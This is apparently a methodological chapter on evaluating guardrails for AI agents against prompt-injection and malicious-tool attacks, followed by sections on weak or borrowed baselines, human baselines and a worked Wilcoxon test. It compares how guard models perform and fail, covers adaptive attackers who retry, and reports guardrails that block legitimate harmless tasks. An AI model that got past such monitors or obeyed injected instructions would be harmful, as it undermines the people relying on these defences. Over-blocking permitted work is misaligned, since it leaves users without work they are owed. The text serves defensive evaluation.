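Random stopping lowers attack success and task success by the same proportion, so an evaluator can often do this check by calculation. The guardrail cut attack success by 80% and task success by 9%. To get attack success down to 6%, random stopping would have to halt 80% of all episodes, and only 14% of ordinary tasks would still succeed. This calculation assumes that a block ends the episode. If a guardrail blocks single actions and the agent can try another route, the evaluator has to run the agent with random blocking, using the same share of blocked actions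 as the guardrail.

Guardrail developers often test on recordings instead of live agents. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small neural network that follows an agent's run step by step and estimates the risk of its next action. The researchers measured how often it raised an alarm on recordings of unsafe runs and of safe ones. A guardrail that raises alarms at random has the same rate for both, so the difference between the two rates measures its selectivity. The table gives results on ASSE-Security, a collection of agent security cases. The differences and the last row are calculated from the published rates.

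| Guardrail | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 67.4 | 82.9 |
| DreamGuard without pretraining | 100.0% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.7% | 1.2% | 41.5 | 59.4 |
| SafePred | 14.7% | 30.8% | −16.1 | 20.5 |
| Flag everything | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | about 68.5 |

Without pretraining, the first of its two training stages, DreamGuard caught every unsafe run by flagging almost everything. An evaluator who measured only the catch rate would have preferred this version to the full one.

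F1, a popular summary score, gives little warning of the problem. It combines the share of unsafe runs that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share *u* of the runs is unsafe, flagging all of them gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1+u}.$$

The published rates imply that about 52% of these runs were unsafe, so a rule that flags everything would score about 68.5. Four of the seven guardrails Lin and colleagues compared scored lower. One was Llama Guard 4, which almost never raised a false alarm and would be far more useful than blocking every run.

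DreamGuard's lead over other safeguards also depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions in the material they read, DreamGuard flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. Llama Guard 4 separated the two better, flagging 67.4% of unsafe runs and 6.3% of safe ones.

Flagging a recording doesn't show that a guardrail would have prevented harm, because a live agent might have behaved safely anyway and may respond to a block in ways the recording cannot show. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Without a guardrail, the agent stayed safe in 9 of the unsafe cases and completed 49 of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. The guardrail therefore accounts for 26 of the 35 safe outcomes, but the agent completed two fewer harmless tasks with it.

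### MAS-Guard and its rivals

Over all six benchmarks, MAS-Guard lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8%. This is an absolute reduction of 22.3 percentage points and a relative reduction of 82% (22.3/27.1). The 82% is relative to the 27.1% of attacks that succeeded without the guardrail, not to all attacks.

Absolute and relative reductions can rank models differently. With Grok-4.3, attack success fell 22.1 points, from 30.9% to 8.8%. That is almost the same drop as for GPT-5.6-Terra, but the relative reduction was only 72% because a larger share of the successful attacks remained.

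The overall figure also depends on the mix of attacks. OverThink attacks made up 2,324 of the 6,615 attack episodes, and MAS-Guard reduced their success rate to zero, which accounts for more than half of the total reduction. Among the other attacks, the success rate fell from 23.0% to 7.5%. Those figures are more relevant to a company that worries more about stolen data than wasted computing.

Kachuee and colleagues ran eight other defences on the same tests. The table shows results for six of them using GPT-5.6-Terra, with relative changes calculated from the published scores.

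| Defence | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% (−82%) | 48.4% (−3%) |
| FIDES (hides untrusted text from the planning model) | 8.2% (−70%) | 43.3% (−13%) |
| Delimiter (labels untrusted text as data) | 9.0% (−67%) | 45.1% (−10%) |
| ToolSafe (checks tool calls) | 10.6% (−61%) | 40.5% (−19%) |
| AgentDoG (judges the run so far) | 13.0% (−52%) | 25.5% (−49%) |
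| AgentDoG-1.5 (a later version) | 19.1% (−30%) | 37.7% (−25%) |
| LlamaFirewall (combines several scanners) | 22.1% (−18%) | 48.5% (−3%) |

AgentDoG halved both attack success and task success. Stopping 49% of episodes at random would have had almost exactly the same result, leaving 13.8% attack success and 25.5% task success. On OverThink alone, AgentDoG lowered both rates by 57%. It was much more selective on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to make an agent call a malicious tool. There it cut attack success by 78% and task success by 22%.

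FIDES beat MAS-Guard on some tests. On AgentLeak, FIDES allowed no leaks, while MAS-Guard allowed 5.0%. On ACIArena, where attacks spread between cooperating agents, 1.2% of attacks succeeded against FIDES and 11.0% against MAS-Guard. But 39.3% of the Agent Security Bench attacks still succeeded against FIDES, so the best choice depends on which attacks a company expects.

The MAS-Guard paper reports this comparison and supplies its own guardrail with policies written for each benchmark. A language model drafted the policies from the benchmark's documentation and sample cases outside the test set. For AgentLeak, the policy for each case listed which fields the agents could and could not disclose. Part of MAS-Guard's lead on that benchmark comes from having this list, which a company would have to write and maintain for its own data.

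Switching the parts of MAS-Guard on and off shows that they work against different attacks. A-Guard, which inspects events inside each agent, alone eliminated OverThink's successes and cut the attack success rate from 44.6% to 15.0% on Agent Security Bench, but only from 24.0% to 23.8% on ACIArena. The semantic checks, which examine message content, halved ACIArena's rate to 12.0% but did not change OverThink's. Overall attack success was 7.8% with A-Guard alone, 21.7% with the semantic checks alone and 5.1% with both. A-Guard looks much stronger partly because OverThink and Agent Security Bench together make up 54% of the attacks.

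OverThink served as an accidental placebo in the same experiment. Kachuee and colleagues installed no semantic or deterministic checks for it, so the versions without A-Guard were in effect unguarded there. Their attack success still ranged from 33.4% to 34.8%, compared with 34.5% for the official unguarded run. Overall attack success was 27.1% without the deterministic checks, which enforce fixed rules, and 26.4% with them, but more than half of that difference came from OverThink, where the checks could not have had any effect.

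The published ablation covers only attack success, so it can't show which part of the safeguard caused task success to fall from 50.0% to 48.4%. Kachuee and colleagues do describe one harmless case in which the semantic checks blocked a request for permitted information.

They also measured task success only on unattacked tasks, which leaves out legitimate requests that arrive together with an attack. In one example, a user wanted a summary of recent research and an attacker had added a malicious instruction. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, so the user got nothing. Delimiter also defeated the attack, but the agent completed part of the work. Both outcomes count as 0% attack success. An evaluator who expects such cases should add a fifth measurement, the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack.

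The results also depend on how the tests handle confirmation requests. MAS-Guard can pause an action and ask the user to approve it, but the tests had no user to answer, so paused actions never went ahead. In practice, users would approve some harmless actions and some harmful ones, which could raise both task success and attack success.

### A tolerated loss, fixed in advance

Kachuee and colleagues set the passing threshold for task success at the lower end of the unguarded agent's 95% confidence interval, which makes small tests easier to pass. If the unguarded agent completes 80% of its tasks, the threshold is about 71% on 100 tasks and 77% on 1,000. A guardrail that lowers the true success rate to 72% would pass about half the time on the smaller test and almost never on the larger one.

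MAS-Guard scored 48.4% on 1,850 ordinary tasks, above the 47.9% needed to pass. The limits were looser on individual benchmarks. ACIArena has only 99 ordinary tasks, so FIDES passed there with 75.8% even though the unguarded agent scored 80.8%.

The rule also doesn't account for the uncertainty in the guarded score. If that score falls inside the unguarded agent's interval, the test found no clear loss, but it may have been too small to detect one.

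In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator must show that the guardrail doesn't reduce performance by more than an acceptable amount. Medical researchers use such tests when a new drug is cheaper or safer than the old one and they need to show that it isn't much less effective. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable loss before the run, then runs the agent with and without the guardrail on the same ordinary tasks and computes a confidence interval for the difference. The guardrail passes only if the interval excludes any loss larger than that limit.

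For pass/fail tasks, let *b* be the number that only the unguarded agent completes and *c* the number that only the guarded agent completes, out of *n*. The mean difference is *d* = (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and an approximate 95% interval is

$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}}.$$

In the invented example, the guarded agent completes 12 fewer tasks out of 200. Suppose first that the guardrail makes the agent fail those 12 tasks and changes no other outcome, so *b* = 12 and *c* = 0. The difference is −6 points, with an interval from −9.3 to −2.7. The guardrail would pass if the tolerated loss were 10 points and fail if it were 5.

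Suppose instead that luck also changes some results, so *b* = 22 and *c* = 10. The difference is still −6 points, but the interval now runs from −11.5 to −0.5, so the guardrail fails even with a tolerance of 10 points. More uncertainty makes this test harder to pass but makes the confidence-interval rule easier to pass.

Strict tolerances need large tests. If the guardrail truly costs nothing and 16% of tasks change result by luck, as in the second case, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

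$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.16}{\delta^2},$$

where δ is the tolerated loss. This gives about 500 tasks for 5 points and 3,100 for 2 points.

MAS-Guard's published scores allow only a rough version of the test. The change in task success was −1.6 points, with an interval from about −4.6 to 1.4 if the guarded and unguarded runs are treated as independent. MAS-Guard would pass with a tolerance of 5 points and fail with 3. Both configurations ran on the same tasks, so results for each task would probably narrow the interval.

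The tolerance should depend on how many tasks the agent completes without a guardrail. On AgentLeak, Muse-Glimmer-30B completed only 18.0% of ordinary tasks without one, so a loss of 5 percentage points would be more than a quarter of the tasks it completed. The tolerance should also depend on the consequences of a successful attack, which is a reason to involve the people who run the service in setting it.

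### Holding the agent fixed

Comparisons between guardrails are fair only if every guardrail protects the same agent. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and changed only the guard model that checked its actions. Each cell below gives attack success first and task success second. For AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, the first number is instead a score for malicious actions.

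| Benchmark | No guard | StepGuard | TS-Guard | ShieldAgent-THU | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 / 89.7 | 1.2 / 90.7 | 6.2 / 92.8 | 18.1 / 85.3 | 12.3 / 93.0 |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 / 73.3 | 9.3 / 66.7 | 13.8 / 70.0 | 20.0 / 70.0 | 15.7 / 70.0 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 / 70.9 | 3.4 / 52.8 | 5.4 / 58.4 | 1.3 / 18.7 | 14.0 / 67.3 |

Zheng and colleagues report in their summary that, averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard cut attack success by 77.3% and lowered task success by only 2.8 points. Task success rose by 1.0 point on AgentDojo and fell by 6.6 on AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, which the average leaves out, it fell by 18.1 points. They acknowledge that no guard had a clearly good trade-off on that benchmark. ShieldAgent-THU had the lowest malicious score there, but with it the agent completed fewer than one in five harmless tasks.

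Guards also slow agents down. On AgentDojo, StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per check and accounted for 7% of total task time. Evaluators should report this delay alongside the four measurements, especially if a customer is waiting.

### When the baseline is another guardrail

If the claim is that a new guardrail is better than an existing one, the existing one is the baseline. Qwen3-4B in the table is the general-purpose model that Zheng and colleagues trained to produce StepGuard. Used as a guard without that training, it lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 12.3%. The training therefore accounts for 11.1 points, less than half of the 23.9-point difference between StepGuard and no guard.

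A narrower claim needs an even closer baseline. Zheng and colleagues developed a training method that gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard currently judges less accurately. To test it, they compared StepGuard with a version trained by the standard method. With StepGuard, attack success was 0.3 points higher on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but task success was 5.4 and 6.7 points higher, respectively. The unguarded agent would have been a poor control for this claim, because the standard version already stopped nearly all the attacks that StepGuard stopped.

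MAS-Guard's advantage also shrinks against a simple alternative. Delimiter, which puts marks around untrusted text and adds a fixed instruction, lowered attack success to 9.0%. With MAS-Guard, attack success was 22.3 points lower than with no defence, but only 4.2 points lower than with Delimiter. MAS-Guard also completed 3.3 points more tasks than Delimiter. A company that already uses Delimiter has to decide whether these two gains justify running a second language model to check the agent.

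*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as the baseline for all its guardrail comparisons. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email and customer service, about a third of which contain malicious instructions, faulty data or other disruptions. Its three guardrails check each proposed tool call for wrong arguments, skipped steps and irrelevant actions. Across six models, they scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher than the safety instructions and rescued 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Because the gain is measured against an existing defence, it may understate what the guardrails would add to an agent that has no safety instructions.

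Naik and colleagues compare alternative defences, but a customer may want to add a new defence to the old one. The right comparison is then between the old defence alone and both together, because the two may stop the same attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

These studies use fixed sets of attacks, so their attack success rates don't reflect that a real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. Zheng and colleagues list adaptive attackers among the situations their tests do not fully cover. Kachuee and colleagues warn that someone could use a guardrail's responses to develop stronger attacks, and they withheld the guardrail's exact prompts for that reason.

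Even without learning, repeated attempts change the picture. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.048)^{20} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attempts are not independent. Some targets may resist every variation of an attack, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns can raise it. The calculation still shows why a low success rate per attempt can be poor protection for a service that lets anyone try again.

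Testing whether a guardrail resists adaptive attacks requires people or programs that can revise their attacks in response to what happens. They need the same time and number of attempts against the guarded and unguarded agents, and they should be free to adapt to each. Otherwise the guardrail can look effective because the attackers gave up sooner, or useless because they had more practice by the time they reached it. The evaluator can report the share of targets compromised within the agreed number of attempts, with and without the guardrail.

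## Weak, borrowed and outdated baselines

Equal effort on the method and the baseline matters in ordinary benchmarks too. Researchers may spend months improving their own method and an afternoon on the baseline. The baseline is then the right kind, but it scores far below what it could achieve.

### Baselines that nobody tuned

Most prediction methods have settings the researcher must choose, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its training data. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping whichever works best on validation data, which the researcher sets aside for this purpose. Rewriting a language model's prompt plays much the same role.

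Reiter's *Use Proper Baselines!* describes a doctoral student whose algorithm narrowly beat a published baseline in one experiment and won by huge margins in the others, where he had programmed the baselines himself. He had carefully tuned his own algorithm but none of the baselines he programmed. Some of these baselines barely did better than always choosing the most common answer.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose each method's accuracy is normally distributed across settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 settings is then on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that tries 20 settings of its own method and one of the baseline can expect a lead of about 3.7 points. Testing on more items would make this lead look more certain without correcting for the unequal tuning.

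Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 deep learning methods for recommending items, all from papers at four leading conferences. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They compared these seven with simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users had chosen, and tried 35 settings of each baseline. Six of the seven often lost to these baselines. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

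One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks. Its original paper gave the best settings for the new method but did not explain how the baselines were tuned. The test hides an item that a user chose and checks whether a method ranks it among its top five recommendations. On the CiteULike-a dataset, the new method succeeded 80.7% of the time, while a tuned rule based on similar users succeeded 82.1% of the time. On the Epinions dataset, the new method scored 42.0%, above the tuned personalised baselines at 35% to 38% but below the 54.3% achieved by recommending the most popular items to everyone. The original paper had not included that popularity baseline.

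Baselines may be poorly tuned if a paper lists settings only for the new method, or if a baseline barely beats a trivial rule. The same is true if the new method beats the researchers' own versions of old methods by much more than it beats published results. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every method the same number of tuning trials on the same validation data and reporting the search. Reiter suggests having someone else build and tune the baselines, because researchers usually hope the baselines will do badly.

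Equal numbers of tuning trials may still not be enough. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, point out that some choices, such as whether to shuffle the training data or stop training early, may never enter the search. Someone experienced with the method would make them without thinking. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024), on clinical prediction, finds that baselines often include only linear terms or ignore interactions between variables. A model without interactions cannot represent a drug that helps only younger patients, however much it is tuned.

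### Scores copied from other papers

Copying a published score saves work and can be safer than a hasty reimplementation, but it also copies any mistakes in the original run. Rendle and colleagues found a serious case on MovieLens 10M, a benchmark for predicting film ratings that is scored by root mean squared error, where lower is better. One standard baseline, Bayesian matrix factorisation, represents each user and each film as a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Earlier papers had reported its error as 0.8197, but with a careful set-up Rendle and colleagues got 0.7633. The best previously published result on the benchmark was 0.7634, so its apparent improvement of 0.056 over this baseline disappeared.

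A significance test would not have revealed the problem. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for this baseline, but setting the baseline up properly changed its score by about 140 times that amount. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies between runs of one set-up, so it can't show whether the set-up is any good.

The published scores had already given reason to doubt the baselines. Two baselines on MovieLens, RSVD and Biased MF, are essentially the same method, but papers reported errors of 0.8256 for one and 0.803 for the other. That difference is larger than the improvement from a leading method of 2013 (0.7815) to the best one of 2017 (0.7634).

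A correctly measured score can also mislead if it comes from a different test. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, researchers reported results on two sets of ratings, and errors on one were typically about 0.007 lower than on the other. Contestants took a year to lower the best error from 0.8712 to 0.8616. Copying a score from the easier set into a table for the harder one could create or hide a difference as large as most of that year's progress.

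Developers also modify benchmarks for language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, mentions that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder. Scores on the original version cannot serve as baselines for the new one.

Researchers can avoid relying on a borrowed score by rerunning the older method with the new items, prompt and grader. Suppose a paper reports 71% for its method and copies 62% for an older one. If the older method scores 69% in the new set-up, the new method accounts for only 2 points of the 9-point gap, and the change of set-up accounts for the other 7. It helps to reproduce the 62% under the original conditions first, because failing to do so suggests a bug. Researchers who move an older method to a new dataset must also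 retune it there. If they cannot rerun it, they can still report the old score and list the known differences, but they should not attribute the gap to their method.

### Old models and convenient choices

McCaslin and colleagues note that companies sometimes compare their models with outdated scores from competitors. An agent evaluation has the same problem if the agent runs on a current model and the baseline on last year's, because the difference in scores then includes a year of progress in models. Readers can check for this only if the paper gives the exact model versions and dates. To support a claim about the scaffold, the evaluator should run both configurations on the current model.

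Outdated baselines can persist in research for years. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes compare a new deep learning method only with earlier deep learning methods. If the first of these beat only an untuned simple method, each later method can beat the one before it without any of them beating a properly tuned version of the simple method. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods. Including a well-tuned simple method in every comparison would expose this problem early.

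For safety claims, comparing a model only with the newest models can also hide growth in total risk, an effect McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing every release with the same fixed baseline.

A researcher may also run several baselines and report only a convenient one. Suppose a team tests five equally good baselines whose measured scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest score will be about 2.3 points below the true value on average, so reporting only that baseline can make an equally good system appear better. Readers rarely see the discarded runs, but they may notice that the baselines change from one table to the next without explanation, or that an obvious one is missing.

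To prevent this, researchers can name the baselines in the plan and report all of them. The main comparison should be with the baseline that did best on the validation data. Choosing the one that did best on the test items would instead bias the comparison in the baseline's favor, because its score would probably include some good luck.

### An automatic check on 36 published results

Reviewers rarely have time to build a strong baseline for each paper they judge. Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build one. Their main experiment used 36 prediction tasks from articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. Each article presented a deep learning method for a scientific problem, such as predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

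For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data, a task description, and the test inputs without their answers. It wrote one program, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four processor cores, without internet access or pretrained models. Its instructions were to write a reasonable baseline, not specifically a simple one. Of the 157 programs that produced valid predictions, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The baselines were therefore simple mainly in that they took little time and few resources to build.

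Ellington and colleagues define simple baseline strength as

$$\frac{M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}}-M_{\text{trivial}}},$$

where *M* is the score on the task's own metric. A strength of 0 matches the trivial predictor, which is a constant answer or a fixed rule, and 1 matches the published method.

In one task, programs predict finger forces from neural recordings. The trivial predictor's error is 5.59 and the published method's is 1.95. Claude's baseline had a median strength of 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91:

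$$\frac{1.91-5.59}{1.95-5.59}=\frac{-3.68}{-3.64}\approx 1.01.$$

The formula works for errors as well as for scores where higher is better, because the two minus signs cancel.

Claude attempted each task five times, and Ellington and colleagues took the median strength of the attempts that produced a score. Across the 36 tasks, median strength was 95.5% and mean strength was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published score on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 157 produced a score, and the other 23 stopped with an error before writing any predictions. Counting the failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

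Six tasks had strengths below 50%, which explains much of the gap between mean and median. In all six, Claude had to work from raw sequences, structure strings or atomic coordinates instead of a table of prepared features. The published methods may have a real advantage on these six, although Claude did well on other tasks with the same kinds of input.

The trivial predictor can be surprisingly good. In a task that involves predicting how chemicals change gene activity, the published method's predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with the measurements, but the trivial predictor reaches 0.86, presumably because some genes are much more active than others whatever the chemical. The method therefore adds 0.11, and a reader who assumed that the trivial predictor would score zero would overestimate this contribution almost ninefold.

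The same strength can also mean very different things on different tasks. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Trivial predictor | Published method | Score at a strength of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity (correlation) | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.962 |
| Solubility (error) | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Finger forces (error) | 5.59 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
| Energies of carbon chains (error) | 11.21 | 0.25 | 1.35 |

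A baseline with 90% strength is almost as accurate as the published method for solubility, but for carbon chains its error is still more than five times as large, which could make it useless to a chemist. Ellington and colleagues caution that equal increases in strength may not be equally useful, so a report should print the original scores beside the ratio.

Another weakness is that the task descriptions included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. Claude could not keep adjusting a program until it reached that score, because each attempt allowed only one run. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues withheld the descriptions and masked scores in the papers' text. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and 0.82 with no paper text, a difference that was not statistically significant in a signed-rank test. Without training data, the median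 fell to 0.17, which suggests that Claude was not simply remembering the answers.

That experiment also shows how much a baseline can depend on one instruction. Without its task description, the finger-force baseline fell from a strength of 1.01 to 0.15, equivalent to an error of about 5.04. The description had specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. An evaluator who overlooked this instruction would have concluded that the published method cut the baseline's error by 61%, even though a properly built baseline does slightly better than it.

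Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the published methods, so their comparison relies on borrowed scores. For 13 tasks, they compared Claude's result on one split of the data with a single published number from a study that had used several splits. The published methods might also improve with more tuning. The 12 matches are good reasons to rerun those comparisons, but they do not show that 12 methods add nothing. The tasks come only from studies that released their data, and those studies may not be typical of the literature.

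The result does fit a pattern seen well beyond recommender systems. Ellington and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues (2023), who found that one-layer linear models beat the Transformer methods they tested for long-term time-series forecasting on nine datasets. They also cite Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025), who found that none of seven deep learning models did better than simple baselines at predicting how altering genes affects cells.

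### People as baselines

Human baselines can have all the same faults. An unmotivated volunteer is like an untuned program, and a human score from an older version of a test is a borrowed score. A 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues called for more care with human baselines, and McCaslin and colleagues use it as a main source for their reporting standard. The problems they take from it include samples too small to give a stable estimate and claims that a model scores "above human average" with no indication of which humans. Researchers also sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare.

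Under the standard, reports should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Reports should give the human scores with their uncertainty and disclose any differences between the human and AI tests. They should also state how much time participants had, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people the study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

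In an invented example in the standard, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a model that scores 68% has not clearly beaten them. With five experts and the same spread of scores, the interval would run from about 44% to 80%, or wider. The example's microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, which is their specialism, and 58.3% on questions about delivery. A model that scored 65% on both would do worse than them on modifying pathogens but better on delivery.

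When human participants make little effort, the human baseline is too low and the model looks more capable than it is. A company advertising a product might welcome that, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it would lead the evaluator to overstate the risk.

Researchers also disagree about which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests research judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid them to study their task's field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. An AI system could pass the first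 standard and fail the second, so a claim of "human-level" performance is hard to interpret unless the report describes the people tested.

Using the best expert attempt also raises the baseline. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above a typical expert. This baseline suits a claim about matching the best of a small group. For a claim about a typical expert, the evaluator should use the average expert score, or at least give the AI system the same number of attempts and keep its best.

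A human baseline is sometimes impossible, for example when the task involves making prohibited substances. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an explanation and another reference point, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of experts before testing. Practice has lagged behind these recommendations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

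### When the strongest baseline is the wrong one

The strongest possible baseline may not be the right one for a claim about practical value. Suppose a hospital identifies high-risk patients with a paper checklist that is right 70% of the time. A new deep learning program is right 81% of the time, and a tuned simple program that no hospital uses is right 80% of the time. The checklist is the correct baseline for the claim that the new program would improve care at this hospital, and the improvement is 11 percentage points.

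But the hospital could install the simple program instead. If the hospital sees only the 11-point gain, it may pay for an expensive system when a cheap one would provide 10 of those points. A claim about practical value therefore needs current practice as its main baseline and the best affordable alternative as a second. Researchers who leave out the alternative because nobody uses it yet hide an option from the people who have to choose. The usual excuse, that building it would take too long, is weaker now that a language model can often produce a good one in a single attempt.

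Equal accuracy does not make two methods equally useful. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that matching a published score does not assess a method's interpretability or the scientific insight it offers. *Stronger Baseline Models* also considers how interpretable a proposed model is, and argues that without strong baselines it is hard to tell whether a transparent model would be less accurate. In medicine, the simpler model is often the one a doctor can check. If a complex method is only as accurate as a simple one, its developers need to show its other benefits directly, for instance by testing whether doctors make better decisions with its explanations.

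Accuracy may also not reflect what users want. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) compared twelve ways of recommending items based on a person's current session, such as a visit to an online shop. Simple nearest-neighbour methods were usually preferable to more complex ones, and participants in a user study also responded well to their recommendations. Without the user study, one could have argued that people preferred the complex methods' suggestions despite the lower accuracy.

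The strongest baseline is sometimes expensive to run. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize combined the work of several teams, each with dozens of models. A single, slightly less accurate model could still have been the better choice for a company that had to run and maintain the system.

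## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, step by step

Running both configurations on the same items produces paired scores. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, checks whether the differences within pairs are larger than chance would readily produce. It does not assume that the differences follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with eight or ten pairs.

In the invented example below, a company compares a new system with a baseline on eight suites of related tasks. Each score is the percentage of tasks completed in a suite.

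| Suite | Baseline | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 34 | +12 |
| 2 | 41 | 48 | +7 |
| 3 | 78 | 75 | −3 |
| 4 | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| 5 | 63 | 68 | +5 |
| 6 | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| 7 | 88 | 87 | −1 |
| 8 | 71 | 75 | +4 |
| **Mean** | **56** | **62** | **+6** |

### Why pairing helps

The suites differ from one another far more than the two configurations do. The baseline scores 22% on suite 1 and 88% on suite 7, and subtracting suite by suite cancels most of this shared difficulty. If *A* is the system's score and *B* the baseline's, then

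$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance in the last term is positive when the two scores rise and fall together, as they do when the same suites are hard for both. In the example, the variances are 305 for the system and 520 for the baseline, and the covariance is 394. The variance of the differences is therefore only 305 + 520 − 2 × 394 = 37.

If the company had tested each configuration on its own random sample of suites, the covariance would have been zero and the variance 825. It would have needed about 22 times as many suites for the same precision. An evaluator who runs both configurations on the same suites but analyzes the scores as two unrelated groups also loses the advantage of pairing. On these numbers, a t-test for unrelated groups gives p = 0.56, while a paired t-test gives p = 0.028.

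Pairing helps less when the two scores are weakly correlated across items. This can happen if all the items are about equally hard and most of the variation comes from randomness in individual runs.

### Ranking the differences

The signed-rank test has five steps:

1. Subtract the baseline's score from the system's on each suite.
2. Drop any difference of exactly zero.
3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks, so two that tie for ranks 4 and 5 each get 4.5.
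4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, then those of the negative ones.
5. Count how many patterns of plus and minus signs would give rank sums at least as extreme.

The example has no zeros or ties, so the ranks are simply 1 to 8.

| Difference | −1 | −3 | +4 | +5 | +7 | +9 | +12 | +15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The negative differences have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 33. As a check, the two sums must total *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 36 for eight pairs.

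The fifth step produces the p-value. Suppose the two configurations were interchangeable, so that it made no difference which one the company called "the system". Each difference could then just as easily have had the opposite sign, and all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. A negative rank sum of 3 or less occurs in only five of them:

- no negative differences (sum 0)
- only rank 1 negative (sum 1)
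- only rank 2 negative (sum 2)
- only rank 3 negative (sum 3)
- ranks 1 and 2 negative (sum 3)

The probability of such a result is 5/256, or about 0.020. The system could also have turned out worse than the baseline, so a two-sided test adds the five mirror-image patterns, which gives a p-value of 10/256, or about 0.039.

### Why other tests give different p-values

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so a loss by 1 point counts as much as a win by 15. The system won on six suites and lost on two. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, 37 have two or fewer negative signs, so the two-sided p-value is 74/256 = 0.289. The signed-rank test gives a much smaller p-value because the two losses are the two smallest differences.

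The paired t-test uses the actual sizes of the differences. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives 6/2.16 = 2.77 and a p-value of about 0.028 if the differences follow a normal distribution. In large samples of normally distributed differences, the signed-rank test needs about 5% more pairs than the t-test to have the same chance of detecting an effect.

A single unusual suite can reverse which test gives the smaller p-value. If the system had gained 60 points on suite 4 instead of 15, that difference would still have rank 8, so the signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.039. The t-test's p-value would rise to 0.15, even though the system had done better, because one extreme value increases the standard error more than the mean.

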